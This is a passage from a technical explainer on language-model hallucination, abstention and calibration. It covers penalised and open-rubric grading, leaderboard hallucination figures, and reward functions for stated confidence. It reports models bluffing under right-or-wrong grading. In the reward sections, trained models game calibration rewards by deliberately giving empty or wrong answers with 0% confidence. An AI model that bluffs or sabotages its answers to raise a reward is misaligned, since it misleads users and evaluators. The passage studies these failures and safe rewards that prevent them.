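| 95%, 80%, 60%, 20% (well ordered and calibrated) | 70 | 52 | 36 | 20 |
| 99%, 97%, 88%, 70% (well ordered, overconfident) | 70 | 40 | 24 | 0 |
| 70% throughout (calibrated, no order) | 70 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The overconfident model loses points at every penalty above zero because it keeps answering below the real threshold. A developer can easily fix this by using a few hundred graded answers to learn that "97%" means 80% and relabelling it, which moves the model up to the first row. Relabelling can't help the model that says 70% throughout, because it is already calibrated. It can only answer everything or nothing unless it gets new information about which of its answers are less reliable. The well-calibrated model in Yona and colleagues' simulation had a milder form of the same problem.

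A single relabelling isn't always enough. If a model is overconfident about law and underconfident about chemistry, its "80%" answers will be right less often in law than in chemistry, and ranking answers from both subjects together by confidence will be less reliable. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) makes the related point that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities it uses contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data.

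Both calibration and ordering can also fail when the questions change. As Rabanser and Papernot corrupted images more heavily, the curve fell further below the bound, so abstaining no longer reliably removed the hard cases. A cut-off that a developer chose using last year's questions may let through far more errors on this year's.

### Guessing under right-or-wrong grading

Most tests of language models set L at 0, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best reply, whatever the model believes. At least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so giving it has a positive expected score, while abstaining scores 0. A model that knows nothing about the birthdays of 1,000 people will score two or three points by guessing a date for each, compared with 0 if it always abstains. Access to a search engine doesn't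 change the argument, because the model still gains by guessing whenever the search finds nothing.

Kalai and colleagues then looked at how ten widely used benchmarks treat "I don't know". Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give abstentions no credit. These include the multiple-choice science test GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam, and SWE-bench, where a model must write a software patch that passes the project's tests. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model marks chat replies on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, Kalai and colleagues suspect that "I don't know" may score lower than a "fair" reply containing invented facts. Several of the ten use language models as graders, and these sometimes mark a confident bluff as correct, so bluffing may raise scores even more than the formula implies.

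Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and AI developers have stopped using some of them since 2025, but the practice continues. SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the test on which o4-mini narrowly beat GPT-5-mini. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page describes an instruction that the evaluators add to each question to stop models from abstaining. It tells models that the exercise is "a guessing game, not a test" and that there is no penalty for being wrong. Because the instruction is open about this, a model that guesses after reading it is doing what the user asked, and its guesses are not evidence of dishonesty.

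A small penalty for wrong answers reverses the ranking of those two models. On the original SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini got 24% right, got 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%, while GPT-5-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. With a penalty of L points per error, their scores per 100 questions are 24 − 75L and 22 − 26L, so GPT-5-mini moves ahead once L is above about 0.04.

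Exams for people have long faced the same problem. The older SAT, a US college entrance exam, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. That puts the threshold for answering at 20%, the chance that a blind guess is right, so blind guessing gained nothing on average. India's engineering and medical entrance exams also deduct points for wrong answers. In all these exams, the instructions state the deduction.

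The proof is about a test-taker. It supports the claim that right-or-wrong grading makes deployed models bluff only if developers train their models towards these scores or use them to choose between versions of a model. That is very plausible, given how prominently developers advertise the results, but it is a claim about what companies do, which the mathematics can't establish.

### Stating the penalty in the question

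Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to write the penalty into the question, which they call an open rubric. The instructions might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer costs 3 points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (Their preprint misprints the penalty at 75% as 2.)

A hidden penalty would also discourage guessing, but developers would have to guess the penalty. In the first table above, a model that answers 80 of the 100 questions beats one that answers 60 if L is 1, and loses to it if L is 3. No single model can win at both penalties unless the question states L. One model can then be the best at every penalty by adjusting how many questions it answers. Evaluators can check whether it does this by asking the same questions at several thresholds and counting the right and wrong answers each time. Kalai and colleagues call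 this skill "behavioral calibration", and it doesn't require the model to state a probability.

They also want the established benchmarks to adopt this change. Researchers have built many separate tests for made-up answers that penalize errors. But if abstaining raises a model's score on one of those tests and lowers it on nine famous benchmarks, the developer still has a good reason to let the model guess.

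In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai and colleagues tested this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The paper that introduced SimpleQA, *Measuring short-form factuality* (2024), sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, which makes it easy to apply any penalty afterwards.

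*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on a lecture by Kalai, describes a test of models with and without a simple consistency check. The check puts the question to the model twice and has the same model judge whether the two answers agree. If they agree, the user gets the first answer. If they don't, the user gets "I don't know". The check is crude, because a model that gives the same wrong date twice passes, and a model that is right the first time and wrong the second fails. It also roughly doubles the computation. Still, the models made fewer false statements with the check than without it.

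The check lowered scores under ordinary accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 0.71 to 0.61 because the check withheld about one in seven of its right answers. A developer who went by accuracy would discard the check. But when the questions came with a stated penalty for errors, the check raised scores.

Some arithmetic shows why the result flips. Without the check, Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong answers to at most 29% of the questions. The check lost the model 10 points per 100 questions, but it gains L points for each wrong answer it withholds. If the model otherwise answered as before, the check would make up for that loss at L = 1 by catching a little over a third of those errors, and at L = 9 by catching about one in 25. Kalai and colleagues also tested whether the differences could be due to chance. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, their code computes bootstrapped p-values by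 rescoring many random resamples of the questions.

Horokh and Rizzo report that, without any retraining, all four models abstained more often when told that the rubric penalized wrong answers. Part of the bluffing under ordinary grading is therefore a response to the rules, or at least to the rules the model infers.

But the models didn't abstain nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by saying "I don't know" to every question. If a share s of the answers a model gives are right and the penalty for a wrong answer is L, each answer earns s − L(1 − s) points on average, which is negative exactly when s is below L/(1 + L). So fewer than 75% of the answers the models chose to give were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

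This limits what better grading can do on its own, because a model may be willing to abstain and still misjudge when to do it. The check's success suggests that the models had information they did not use, since a second attempt at the question exposed errors in the first. The section "Whether training for calibration lowers accuracy" discusses whether developers can train a model to notice such errors without asking twice. These results come from a hard test, since SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be difficult for GPT-4, and the unaided models would presumably have scored above zero more often on easier ones.

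### When nobody states a threshold

Hardly any chatbot users write "answer only if you are 75% sure". A model could learn to account for penalties when a test states them and keep bluffing everywhere else. Open rubrics would then produce good test scores without making the model much more honest in ordinary use.

The right confidence threshold for answering depends on context that the question leaves out. Horokh and Rizzo give the example of a birthday. A wrong date may do no harm in idle conversation, but it could be dangerous in a hospital where staff use the birthday to verify a patient's treatment. A flat penalty of 1 for wrong answers, which they report Anthropic used in a 2026 evaluation, sets the threshold at 50% in both settings. This encourages a model that is 55% sure of the patient's birthday to state it.

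Kalai and colleagues accept that no evaluator can work out the ideal penalty for every problem, product and group of users, but they argue that a test doesn't need it. The thresholds can be arbitrary or even random, as long as they are stated in the question, because the test is meant to measure whether the model can act on any threshold it is given. The threshold can also go in the system message, the standing instructions a business gives a model before customers use it. A hospital could set a 99% threshold there, so its staff wouldn't have to think about it.

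That answers the objection for businesses that know their own risks, but not for someone who asks a general chatbot about a birthday. In that case, the model has to infer the threshold from context, and it will sometimes infer the wrong one.

The first table illustrates the effect of such mistakes. If the model acts on a penalty of 1 per error when the true penalty is 9, it answers 80 questions and scores −60 points instead of 20, a loss of 80. In the opposite case, it answers 40 questions and scores 36 instead of 52, a loss of 16. Other numbers would give other gaps, but an abstention can never lose more than the value of one right answer, while an error can lose many times that. This is an argument for leaning towards caution when the model has no information about the stakes.

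The model can also avoid choosing a threshold by saying how sure it is, as Yona and colleagues recommend, and leaving the decision to the user. Kalai and colleagues worry that this produces unnatural sentences, such as a claim to be 1/365 certain of somebody's birthday. That would be silly, but at 1/365 the model could just say that it doesn't know. At 60%, "probably" or "I think so, but check" sounds normal. A reward for stated confidence can cover many thresholds at once (see "Rewarding an answer and its stated confidence together").

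The objection now only limits what we can conclude from a good score on an open-rubric test. Such a score shows that a model can follow a threshold when given one, but it is little evidence of which threshold the model uses when none is given.

### Whether the most accurate models admit ignorance

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, regularly publishes figures on how often models abstain. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced its test, originally 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, among them law, health and software engineering. Besides accuracy, the company reports two numbers for each model:

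- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, which means wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions together.
- The index is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. It runs from −100 to 100, and the company now calls it the net score.

The index is the penalised score with L = 1, so its threshold is 50%.

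The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those where it abstained or gave a partial answer. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reported the highest accuracy so far, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. Since the model did not answer 43% of the questions correctly, it was wrong on about 37% of all questions, not 86%. It abstained or gave a partial answer on only about 6%.

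The table compares GPT-5.5 with two rivals from that month and with two of the leaders in November 2026. The first three models took the original test and the last two took version 1.1. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the company's published figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | about 37% | 86% | 20 |
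| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | about 55% | about 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 46% | about 20% | 36% | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |

In April, the most accurate of the three models ranked last among them on the index, according to Artificial Analysis's leaderboard at the time. GPT-5.5 had still gained 14 points over its predecessor, GPT-5.4, which Artificial Analysis attributed mostly to greater knowledge, with only a modest improvement in hallucination. A model can therefore move up this ranking through greater knowledge, even if it is almost as unlikely as before to abstain when it lacks the answer.

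*AA-Omniscience v1.1* appeared in October 2026 with 3,000 questions. It leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original, and figures from the two versions aren't comparable. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the index on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The most accurate model, Fable 5.1, is still not the one that best admits ignorance. When it doesn't produce the right answer, it gives a wrong one about two times in three.

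Excluding partial answers, about 93% of the answers Gemini 4 Carbon chose to give were right, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5 and 76% for Fable 5.1. With a penalty of 9, it would score about 18 on these same responses, while all three April models would fall below zero at a penalty of only 3, much like the four models in the *Nature* experiment. The comparison is rough because the questions differ and nobody told these models about a penalty of 3 or 9. Still, it suggests that the negative scores were specific to one generation of models and are not a permanent feature of the technology.

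Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy was nine points lower than Fable 5.1's, but the figures don't show whether this is because it admitted uncertainty or because it knows less. It abstained or gave partial answers on about 37% of the questions. If it had guessed on all of those and been right a quarter of the time, it would have matched Fable 5.1's accuracy. In that case it knows just as much and was correct to withhold answers below the 50% threshold. If nearly all its guesses would have been wrong, it knows less. An evaluator could find out by asking the same questions again with a stated penalty of zero for wrong answers.

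Top scores on the index have risen quickly. When the test was launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. Claude 4.1 Opus led because it made few false statements, while GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 ranked high mainly because of their accuracy. Later, still using the original questions, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 first on both the index, with 43, and accuracy, with 65%. Those two figures imply that it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly and had a hallucination rate of about 63%, so its lead came from accuracy rather than from admitting ignorance. Artificial Analysis then ranked GPT-6 Astra first on the index, with 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 first on accuracy.

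A low hallucination rate means little without the model's accuracy. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of 0. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on those two earlier leaderboards, 1%. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but it isn't among the top three on the index, so its accuracy is at most about 48%.

The hallucination rate also gets worse when a model replaces an abstention with a right answer, because the number of wrong answers stays the same while the number of responses that aren't correct shrinks. The rate now counts towards the company's overall ranking of AI models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the overall score, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. That gives developers some reward when their models abstain,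 which is more than the nine benchmarks in Kalai and colleagues' count offered. But suppose a model with Fable 5.1's figures gave right answers to 1% of the test's questions, all of which it used to abstain on. Its hallucination rate would rise from about 69% to 71%, and its combined contribution from the two parts would fall from 8.36 points to 8.35, even though the same change would raise its score on the index by a full point.

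## Rewarding an answer and its stated confidence together

A weather forecaster cannot affect whether it rains, but a language model that states how likely its answer is to be right also chooses that answer. A proper scoring rule still makes the honest probability the best one to state for any given answer, but it can score a worse answer higher than a better one.

Suppose a developer trains a model using only the negated Brier score as its reward, so that higher is better. If the model's answer has a chance c of being right and the model honestly states c, its expected reward is −c(1 − c). This is 0 when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and negative in between. A model that is 30% sure of somebody's birthday has an expected reward of −0.21 if it gives its best guess with "30%". If it answers "the 40th of March" with "0%", it gets 0, the highest possible reward. The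 second reply is useless, even though the model honestly states its confidence.

### How much a right answer has to pay

The natural repair is a joint reward that adds 1 point for a right answer and gives the Brier term a weight k. An honest model then expects

c − kc(1 − c).

With k = 1 this simplifies to c², which increases as c goes from 0 to 1, so a more probable answer always has a higher expected reward. With k = 2 it is c(2c − 1), which is negative when c is below 0.5. The model can then do better by giving up, meaning it gives an answer sure to be wrong, such as "Unknown", with 0% confidence. For any k above 1, giving up beats an honest attempt when c is below 1 − 1/k.

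The last column of the table uses the logarithmic score instead, again with 1 point for a right answer. The expected reward is then c + c ln c + (1 − c) ln(1 − c).

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier score alone | Correctness + Brier (k = 1) | Correctness + Brier (k = 2) | Correctness + log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (giving up) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
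| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the log score, an honest attempt scores higher on average than giving up only when the answer is more than about 64.8% likely to be right. Training with this score would therefore encourage a model to discard some answers to which it assigns a better-than-even probability of being correct.

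With k = 2, a model that states 10% confidence gets −0.62 if its answer is right and −0.02 if it is wrong, so the right answer scores 0.6 points lower. Right answers score lower than wrong ones at every stated confidence below 25%, and the expected reward of a model that states its confidence honestly is lowest at 25%. Between 25% and 50%, a slightly better answer raises that expected reward, but giving up altogether raises it more.

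With the Brier score, a right answer never gets a lower reward than a wrong answer given with the same confidence, as long as the bonus for right answers is at least as large as the weight on the Brier term. No finite bonus guarantees this with the log score, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as its stated confidence approaches 0%. With a bonus of 1, right answers get a lower reward than wrong ones at stated confidences below about 27%. A bonus of 5.3 shrinks that range to below about 0.5%.

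### The theorem and its general form

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves two things about the version with k = 1. For any answer the model might give, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being right. When the model states its confidence this way, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues also trained models with this reward and called the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards).

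The result also extends to other proper scores. At a given stated confidence, a proper score may penalise a right answer more than a wrong one. If this difference has an upper limit, a bonus of that size for right answers is enough. For the Brier score, the difference is largest at a stated confidence of 0%, where the penalty is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the bonus must be at least 1. For the log score, the difference has no upper limit, so no fixed bonus is enough.

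Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, drop the assumption of a fixed bonus. They allow any smooth pair of functions, f(r) for a right answer and g(r) for a wrong one, where r is the stated confidence. They call it "confidence reward hacking" when a model answers badly on purpose to earn more, and they call a pair that gives no reason to do so "non-hackable", or safe for short. A pair is safe exactly when it meets these conditions:

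1. At every r, r·f′(r) + (1 − r)·g′(r) = 0. If a model nudges its stated confidence away from the honest value, the possible gain and the possible loss cancel out.
2. As r rises, f never falls and g never rises.
3. At r = 0, a right answer pays at least as much as a wrong one.

The first two conditions make the score proper. The third concerns the choice of answer and only has to hold at a stated confidence of zero. As stated confidence increases, f can only rise and g can only fall, so a right answer always scores at least as high as a wrong one given with the same confidence. A safe reward therefore never gives a badly calibrated model a lower score for finding a better answer.

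The convex curve from the section on proper scores shows the same result. Its slope at any point is f − g, so a proper score is safe if its curve never slopes downwards. The curve for the Brier score alone slopes downwards until 50%. A bonus for right answers tilts the whole curve upwards, and a bonus of 1 is just enough to make it level at the left-hand end.

Correctness-only training passes the test too, but only in a weak sense, because its reward ignores the stated confidence.

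Shuford, Albert and Massengill worked out the general form of proper pairs in *Admissible probability measurement procedures* (1966). According to Tan and colleagues, they also considered a respondent who lists several possible answers, gives a probability for each, and receives a constant bonus if the right one is on the list. They did not require that a better answer always receive a higher reward, which is the condition that matters when a model is learning to do the task and to state its confidence at the same time.

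A developer may want a model to give up sometimes, for instance when a bad guess could hurt a patient. A weight above 1 encourages this. With k = 10, an honest attempt earns more than giving up only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right. Tan and colleagues also describe a way to turn any safe reward into one with a chosen cut-off, by subtracting from f and g their values at that cut-off. However, the cut-off is the lowest point of the new expected-reward curve, and giving up can still earn more than an honest attempt above it. For example, applying this method to the k = 1 reward with a cut-off of 20% makes the expected reward (c − 0.2)². Giving up then earns 0.04, and an honest attempt earns more only when c is above 40%.

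### Averaging over many penalties

In the open-rubric tests of Kalai and colleagues, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the correctness threshold. These tests lead to the same family of rewards.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tried to train a model directly on these tests. In a preliminary experiment, they gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, mathematics problems with a randomly chosen threshold stated in each prompt. The model hardly changed how often it abstained when the threshold changed. At a threshold of 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, it abstained too often and was often less accurate than a model trained in the ordinary way. Wu and colleagues attribute these results to the noise that the random thresholds added to the reward.

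Wu and colleagues then asked the model for an answer and a confidence r, and had the grader apply every threshold at once. The grader counts the answer at thresholds up to r and an abstention at thresholds above r. To keep the penalties finite, they rescaled the points so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and abstaining earns 2t − 1, where t is the threshold. This leaves the best choice at each threshold unchanged.

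If all thresholds between 0 and 1 count equally, a right answer scores r from the thresholds at which it counts as given and r − r² from the rest, for a total of 2r − r², or 1 − (1 − r)². A wrong answer scores −r from the first group and r − r² from the second, for a total of −r². These totals match the joint reward with k = 1, so weighting all thresholds equally also gives equal weight to correctness and the Brier score.

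An average of this kind is safe because, at any one threshold, a model that may abstain can't expect to lose by having a better answer. If it abstains, its reward stays the same, and if it answers, its expected reward rises with its chance of being right. An average over thresholds has the same property. Tan and colleagues also prove the converse, that every safe reward is a weighted average of such tests plus two constants, one for right answers and one for wrong answers, with the first at least as large as the second.

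Schervish also added up losses over all thresholds, but his sum gave the Brier score without the bonus, because the two schemes treat inaction differently. Schervish's penalizes people for failing to act on something that turns out true, but not for ignoring something false. A model that may choose the claim can therefore avoid every penalty by choosing a false one and ignoring it. In the tests of Kalai and colleagues, abstaining scores the same whether or not the withheld answer was right, so a model gains nothing by making sure that answer is wrong. Averaged over thresholds on the Brier scale, the two schemes differ by exactly 1 point for a right answer.

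Other weights give other members of the family. If the grader averages the original points without rescaling them, a right answer earns r and a wrong one earns r + ln(1 − r). Tan and colleagues call this the Brier-log hybrid. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence loses 3.6 points, compared with 0.98 under the k = 1 reward. Wu and colleagues also put most of the weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, but leave out the extreme ends, and obtain a clipped version of the log score. Clipping treats all very low confidences as the same small number, which removes the unlimited penalty.

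### What models do when giving up pays

A reward can favor giving up without any model learning to do it. Damani and colleagues tested this in several experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model.

In the first, they took a version of the model that correctness-only training had already made good at HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several supplied texts. They trained it further with the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell from 63% to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. When they applied the same reward only to the part of the output after the answer, so that training could no longer change how the model chose its answers, accuracy stayed at 62%.

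They also built a toy task in which a hidden process repeatedly draws one of five options, each with a fixed probability. The model sees between zero and five draws and has to predict the next one, or it may give the invalid answer "−1" with confidence 0. A good prediction is often less than 50% likely to be right, so the log score favours giving up even with a bonus of 1. The model trained with the log score chose "−1" almost every time and had an accuracy of zero. The model trained with the Brier version got 34% right, with an expected calibration error of 0.02.

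On HotpotQA itself, the log score did little harm. The model trained with it reached 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version, and showed no sign of giving up. But every test question came with both of the texts needed to answer it, whereas two thirds of the training questions lacked one or both. The test score therefore can't show whether the model had learned to give up on questions with missing texts.

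Tan and colleagues tested those questions. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a smaller model from the same family, with each of 13 rewards on each of four datasets. The model had to write its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Two of the datasets, BigMath and DeepMath, are collections of mathematics problems. The other two are HotpotQA and a modified version that keeps both relevant texts for a third of the questions, removes one for another third and removes both for the rest, so that the model has to rely on its memory.

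When the reward was the Brier score or the log score alone, accuracy was below 0.1% on all four datasets. The next table shows accuracy for rewards that also give credit for a right answer.

| Questions | Correctness only | Brier, k = 1 | Brier, k = 2 | Log score, bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified HotpotQA, both texts kept | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% |
| Modified HotpotQA, one text removed | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 6.2% |
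| Modified HotpotQA, both texts removed | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| Original HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| BigMath, easiest third | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 93.9% |
| BigMath, hardest third | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 27.5% |
| DeepMath, all questions | 42.4% | 40.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On modified HotpotQA, the model trained with k = 2 lost about a sixth of its right answers when both texts were present and more than half when both were missing. The formula predicts this, since giving up increases the reward only on questions the model is unlikely to get right. Giving up also raised the model's average reward. Based on its published accuracy and Brier score, it averaged 0.049 points under the k = 2 reward, while the replies of the k = 1 model, which answered far more questions correctly, would have averaged only 0.009.

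Judging these models by calibration would favor the wrong one. Of all the rewards in the table, the log score gave the best calibration figures on modified HotpotQA, with an expected calibration error of 0.02 and an AUROC of 0.97, but the model's accuracy was 9.5%. The k = 1 reward gave 0.06 and 0.75, with an accuracy of 41.7%. A model that says "Unknown, 0%" to most questions is almost perfectly calibrated, and its confidence easily separates those replies from the few questions it does answer. Accuracy minus the Brier score, which is the average k = 1 reward, ranks the two models correctly, giving 0.05 for the log-score model and 0.21 for the k = 1 model.

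The size of the damage roughly follows the break-even points. On BigMath and the original HotpotQA, ordinary training produces a model that is right about two thirds of the time, which is above the break-even points of 50% and 65%. On DeepMath and modified HotpotQA it is right 42% of the time, which is below both. Qwen 3 4B, a stronger model, did not collapse on DeepMath with the log score and got 79% right. (Frequent formatting errors make it hard to compare the rewards with each other in that experiment.)

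Other results fit this pattern less well. Accuracy on the hardest third of BigMath is well below the 50% break-even, yet setting k = 2 had little effect there. On DeepMath, the model gave up even on problems it should have answered. On the easiest third of the problems, the k = 1 model's replies would have earned about 0.06 points on average under k = 2, so a model that answered those problems and gave up on the rest would have scored higher than one that gave up on everything. Whether a model finds the loophole, and whether it then gives up only where doing so increases its reward, seems to depend on the course of training as well as on the reward. Tan and colleagues leave that question open.

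They did find a safe way to use the log score. They treated a stated confidence of 0, the lowest their model could write, as 1/202. They then reduced the weight of the log term until right answers received a lower reward than wrong ones only at confidences below 1/203, which the model could not express. With this reward, the model scored 43.3% on DeepMath and 41.9% on modified HotpotQA, about the same as with correctness-only training.

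### Safe rewards that lean one way

All strictly proper rewards favour the honest report, but they differ in how heavily they penalise departures from it. Tan and colleagues order the safe ones from most lenient towards overconfidence to most severe. Correctness-only training is at the lenient end, the k = 1 reward is in the middle, and the Brier-log hybrid is at the severe end. Two adjustable families, which they call Overconfidence-k and Underconfidence-k, cover the range between these points.

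The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the formulas, assuming an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The last two give average stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, for Qwen 2.5 3B after training.

| Reward | Cost of stating 90% | Cost of stating 50% | Excess confidence, BigMath | Excess confidence, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 32 | 33 |
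| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 18 | 33 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | 4 | 13 |
| Brier, k = 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 2 | 12 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 | −4 | 11 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | 1 | 11 |

A very small penalty for false confidence isn't always enough. Overconfidence-1000 left the model about as overconfident on HotpotQA as correctness-only training did. Most of the improvement came with Overconfidence-4, which has a penalty about four times as large. Increasing the penalty further had a modest effect, and even the harshest reward left the model overconfident on HotpotQA. With Qwen 3 4B on modified HotpotQA, the order at the harsh end was reversed, as the hybrid left the model overconfident by 18 points and the k = 1 reward by 15.

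Tan and colleagues explain the lean by arguing that a model unsure of its own chance of success has a reason to err in the direction that is penalized less. This can't be the whole explanation, because it isn't true of an ideal reasoner. If a model thinks its chance of being right is equally likely to be 50% or 90%, its overall chance is 70%, and every strictly proper reward makes 70% the best report. But a model whose stated confidence misses its target at random does best to aim a little low if an overshoot is penalized more than an undershoot of the same size.

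Safe rewards mostly had little effect on accuracy. On BigMath, all seven that depend on the stated confidence gave accuracy within a percentage point of that from correctness-only training, and most of them did so on the two HotpotQA datasets. The clear exceptions are on DeepMath. The next table shows accuracy on DeepMath alongside how much more reward the formulas give an honest model for raising its chance of being right from 10% to 20%.

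| Reward | Gain from raising the chance from 10% to 20% | Accuracy on DeepMath | Accuracy on BigMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.100 | 42.4% | 67.4% |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.046 | 42.9% | 66.9% |
| Brier, k = 1 | 0.030 | 40.6% | 66.8% |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.021 | 39.2% | 67.7% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.016 | 26.4% | 66.8% |

The hybrid reward lost the model more than a third of its right answers, although it never favors a worse answer. A plausible reason is that it gives so little reward for progress on hard problems. Correctness-only training rewards every extra percentage point of success equally, but a joint reward gives almost nothing for the first few, because a model that is right 20% of the time and honest about it still has a poor Brier score. A model that fails most of the problems at first therefore gets only a weak signal when it improves. The order of the DeepMath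 results fits this explanation fairly well. But the hybrid did no such harm on the hardest third of BigMath, where the model was also usually wrong at first, so something else must be involved.

Qwen 3 4B had a similar but smaller loss in accuracy. On modified HotpotQA questions with both texts removed, it got 21.3% right with correctness-only training, 18.9% with the k = 1 reward and 18.1% with the hybrid. It did much worse with the two unsafe rewards, getting 13.8% right with k = 2 and 10.5% with the log score.

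A developer who worries about this can make k smaller. Every value from 0 to 1 is safe, and with k = 0.5, raising the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 20% increases the expected reward by 0.065 instead of 0.030. A smaller k also weakens the incentive for honesty. Stating 90% when the truth is 70% then lowers the expected reward by 0.02 instead of 0.04. The best possible policy is the same for every positive k up to 1, so the trade-off is in how easily a model learns each skill, and it may still be possible to have both. The section "Whether training for calibration lowers accuracy" covers the evidence from larger training runs.

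### One answer that a grader can check

The theorem covers a model that gives one answer, which a grader marks as completely right or completely wrong. Exam questions fit this description, but much of what people ask of chatbots doesn't. A summary may contain nine true statements and one false one, and a single probability of being right describes it poorly. Wu and colleagues trained a model to attach a confidence to each step of a solution, but they had no labels for the individual steps and had to rely on whether the final answer was right.

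The grader also has to be reliable, because a model maximises its expected reward by stating the probability that the grader will accept its answer. If the grader wrongly rejects one right answer in ten, a model that is 80% sure of being right does best by stating 72%, so the reward trains it to understate its confidence. On HotpotQA, Tan and colleagues counted an answer as right if its words overlapped enough with the reference answer, which is bound to misjudge some paraphrases. They removed yes/no and multiple-choice questions from DeepMath partly because the format of the reference answers often didn't match that of the question.

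Questions that can't be answered from the material supplied are harder still. If both relevant texts are missing, "the sources don't contain the answer" is true, and a model might reasonably be 100% confident in it. The graders in these experiments would mark it wrong, so a wild guess with a confidence near 0% would earn a higher reward. Tan and colleagues don't say which reply is better. The theorem can't determine this either, because it starts from a given list of right answers.

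The phrase "chance of being right" is also somewhat ambiguous, because once a model has written down an answer to an arithmetic problem, that answer is either right or wrong. As Damani and colleagues note, the probability in the theorem must mean the uncertainty of a predictor with limited information or limited time to compute. Such a predictor can be 60% sure of its answer to a sum that a calculator would solve immediately. The reward encourages it to report that 60% honestly. It also encourages it to check the sum, because checking makes the final answer more likely to be right and so raises the expected reward.

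## Whether training for calibration lowers accuracy

A joint reward for accuracy and honesty can make one policy best for both, but training moves a model towards that policy in small steps and usually stops well short of it. Several teams have therefore trained the same model twice, once for correctness alone and once with a joint reward, and compared the results. In one comparison, the joint reward lowered accuracy by about a point. In another, which used the same joint reward, the model gave almost a fifth fewer right answers on a mathematics exam.

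### Why correctness-only training leaves models overconfident

Correctness-only training doesn't score stated confidence, so it doesn't correct a model that starts out overconfident. Before training, the Qwen2.5-7B model that Damani and colleagues used got 39.7% of HotpotQA questions right, with an ECE of 0.53. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its average stated confidence was about 93%. After correctness-only training, it got 63.0% right, and its stated confidence was close to 100% on almost every question. Its ECE fell to 0.37, but only because it was right more often. On six other datasets, its accuracy barely changed and its ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

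This model had not been trained to state its confidence. After it finished each answer, Damani and colleagues added the start of a sentence for it to complete with a number between 0 and 100. These numbers had an AUROC of 0.50, so they were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

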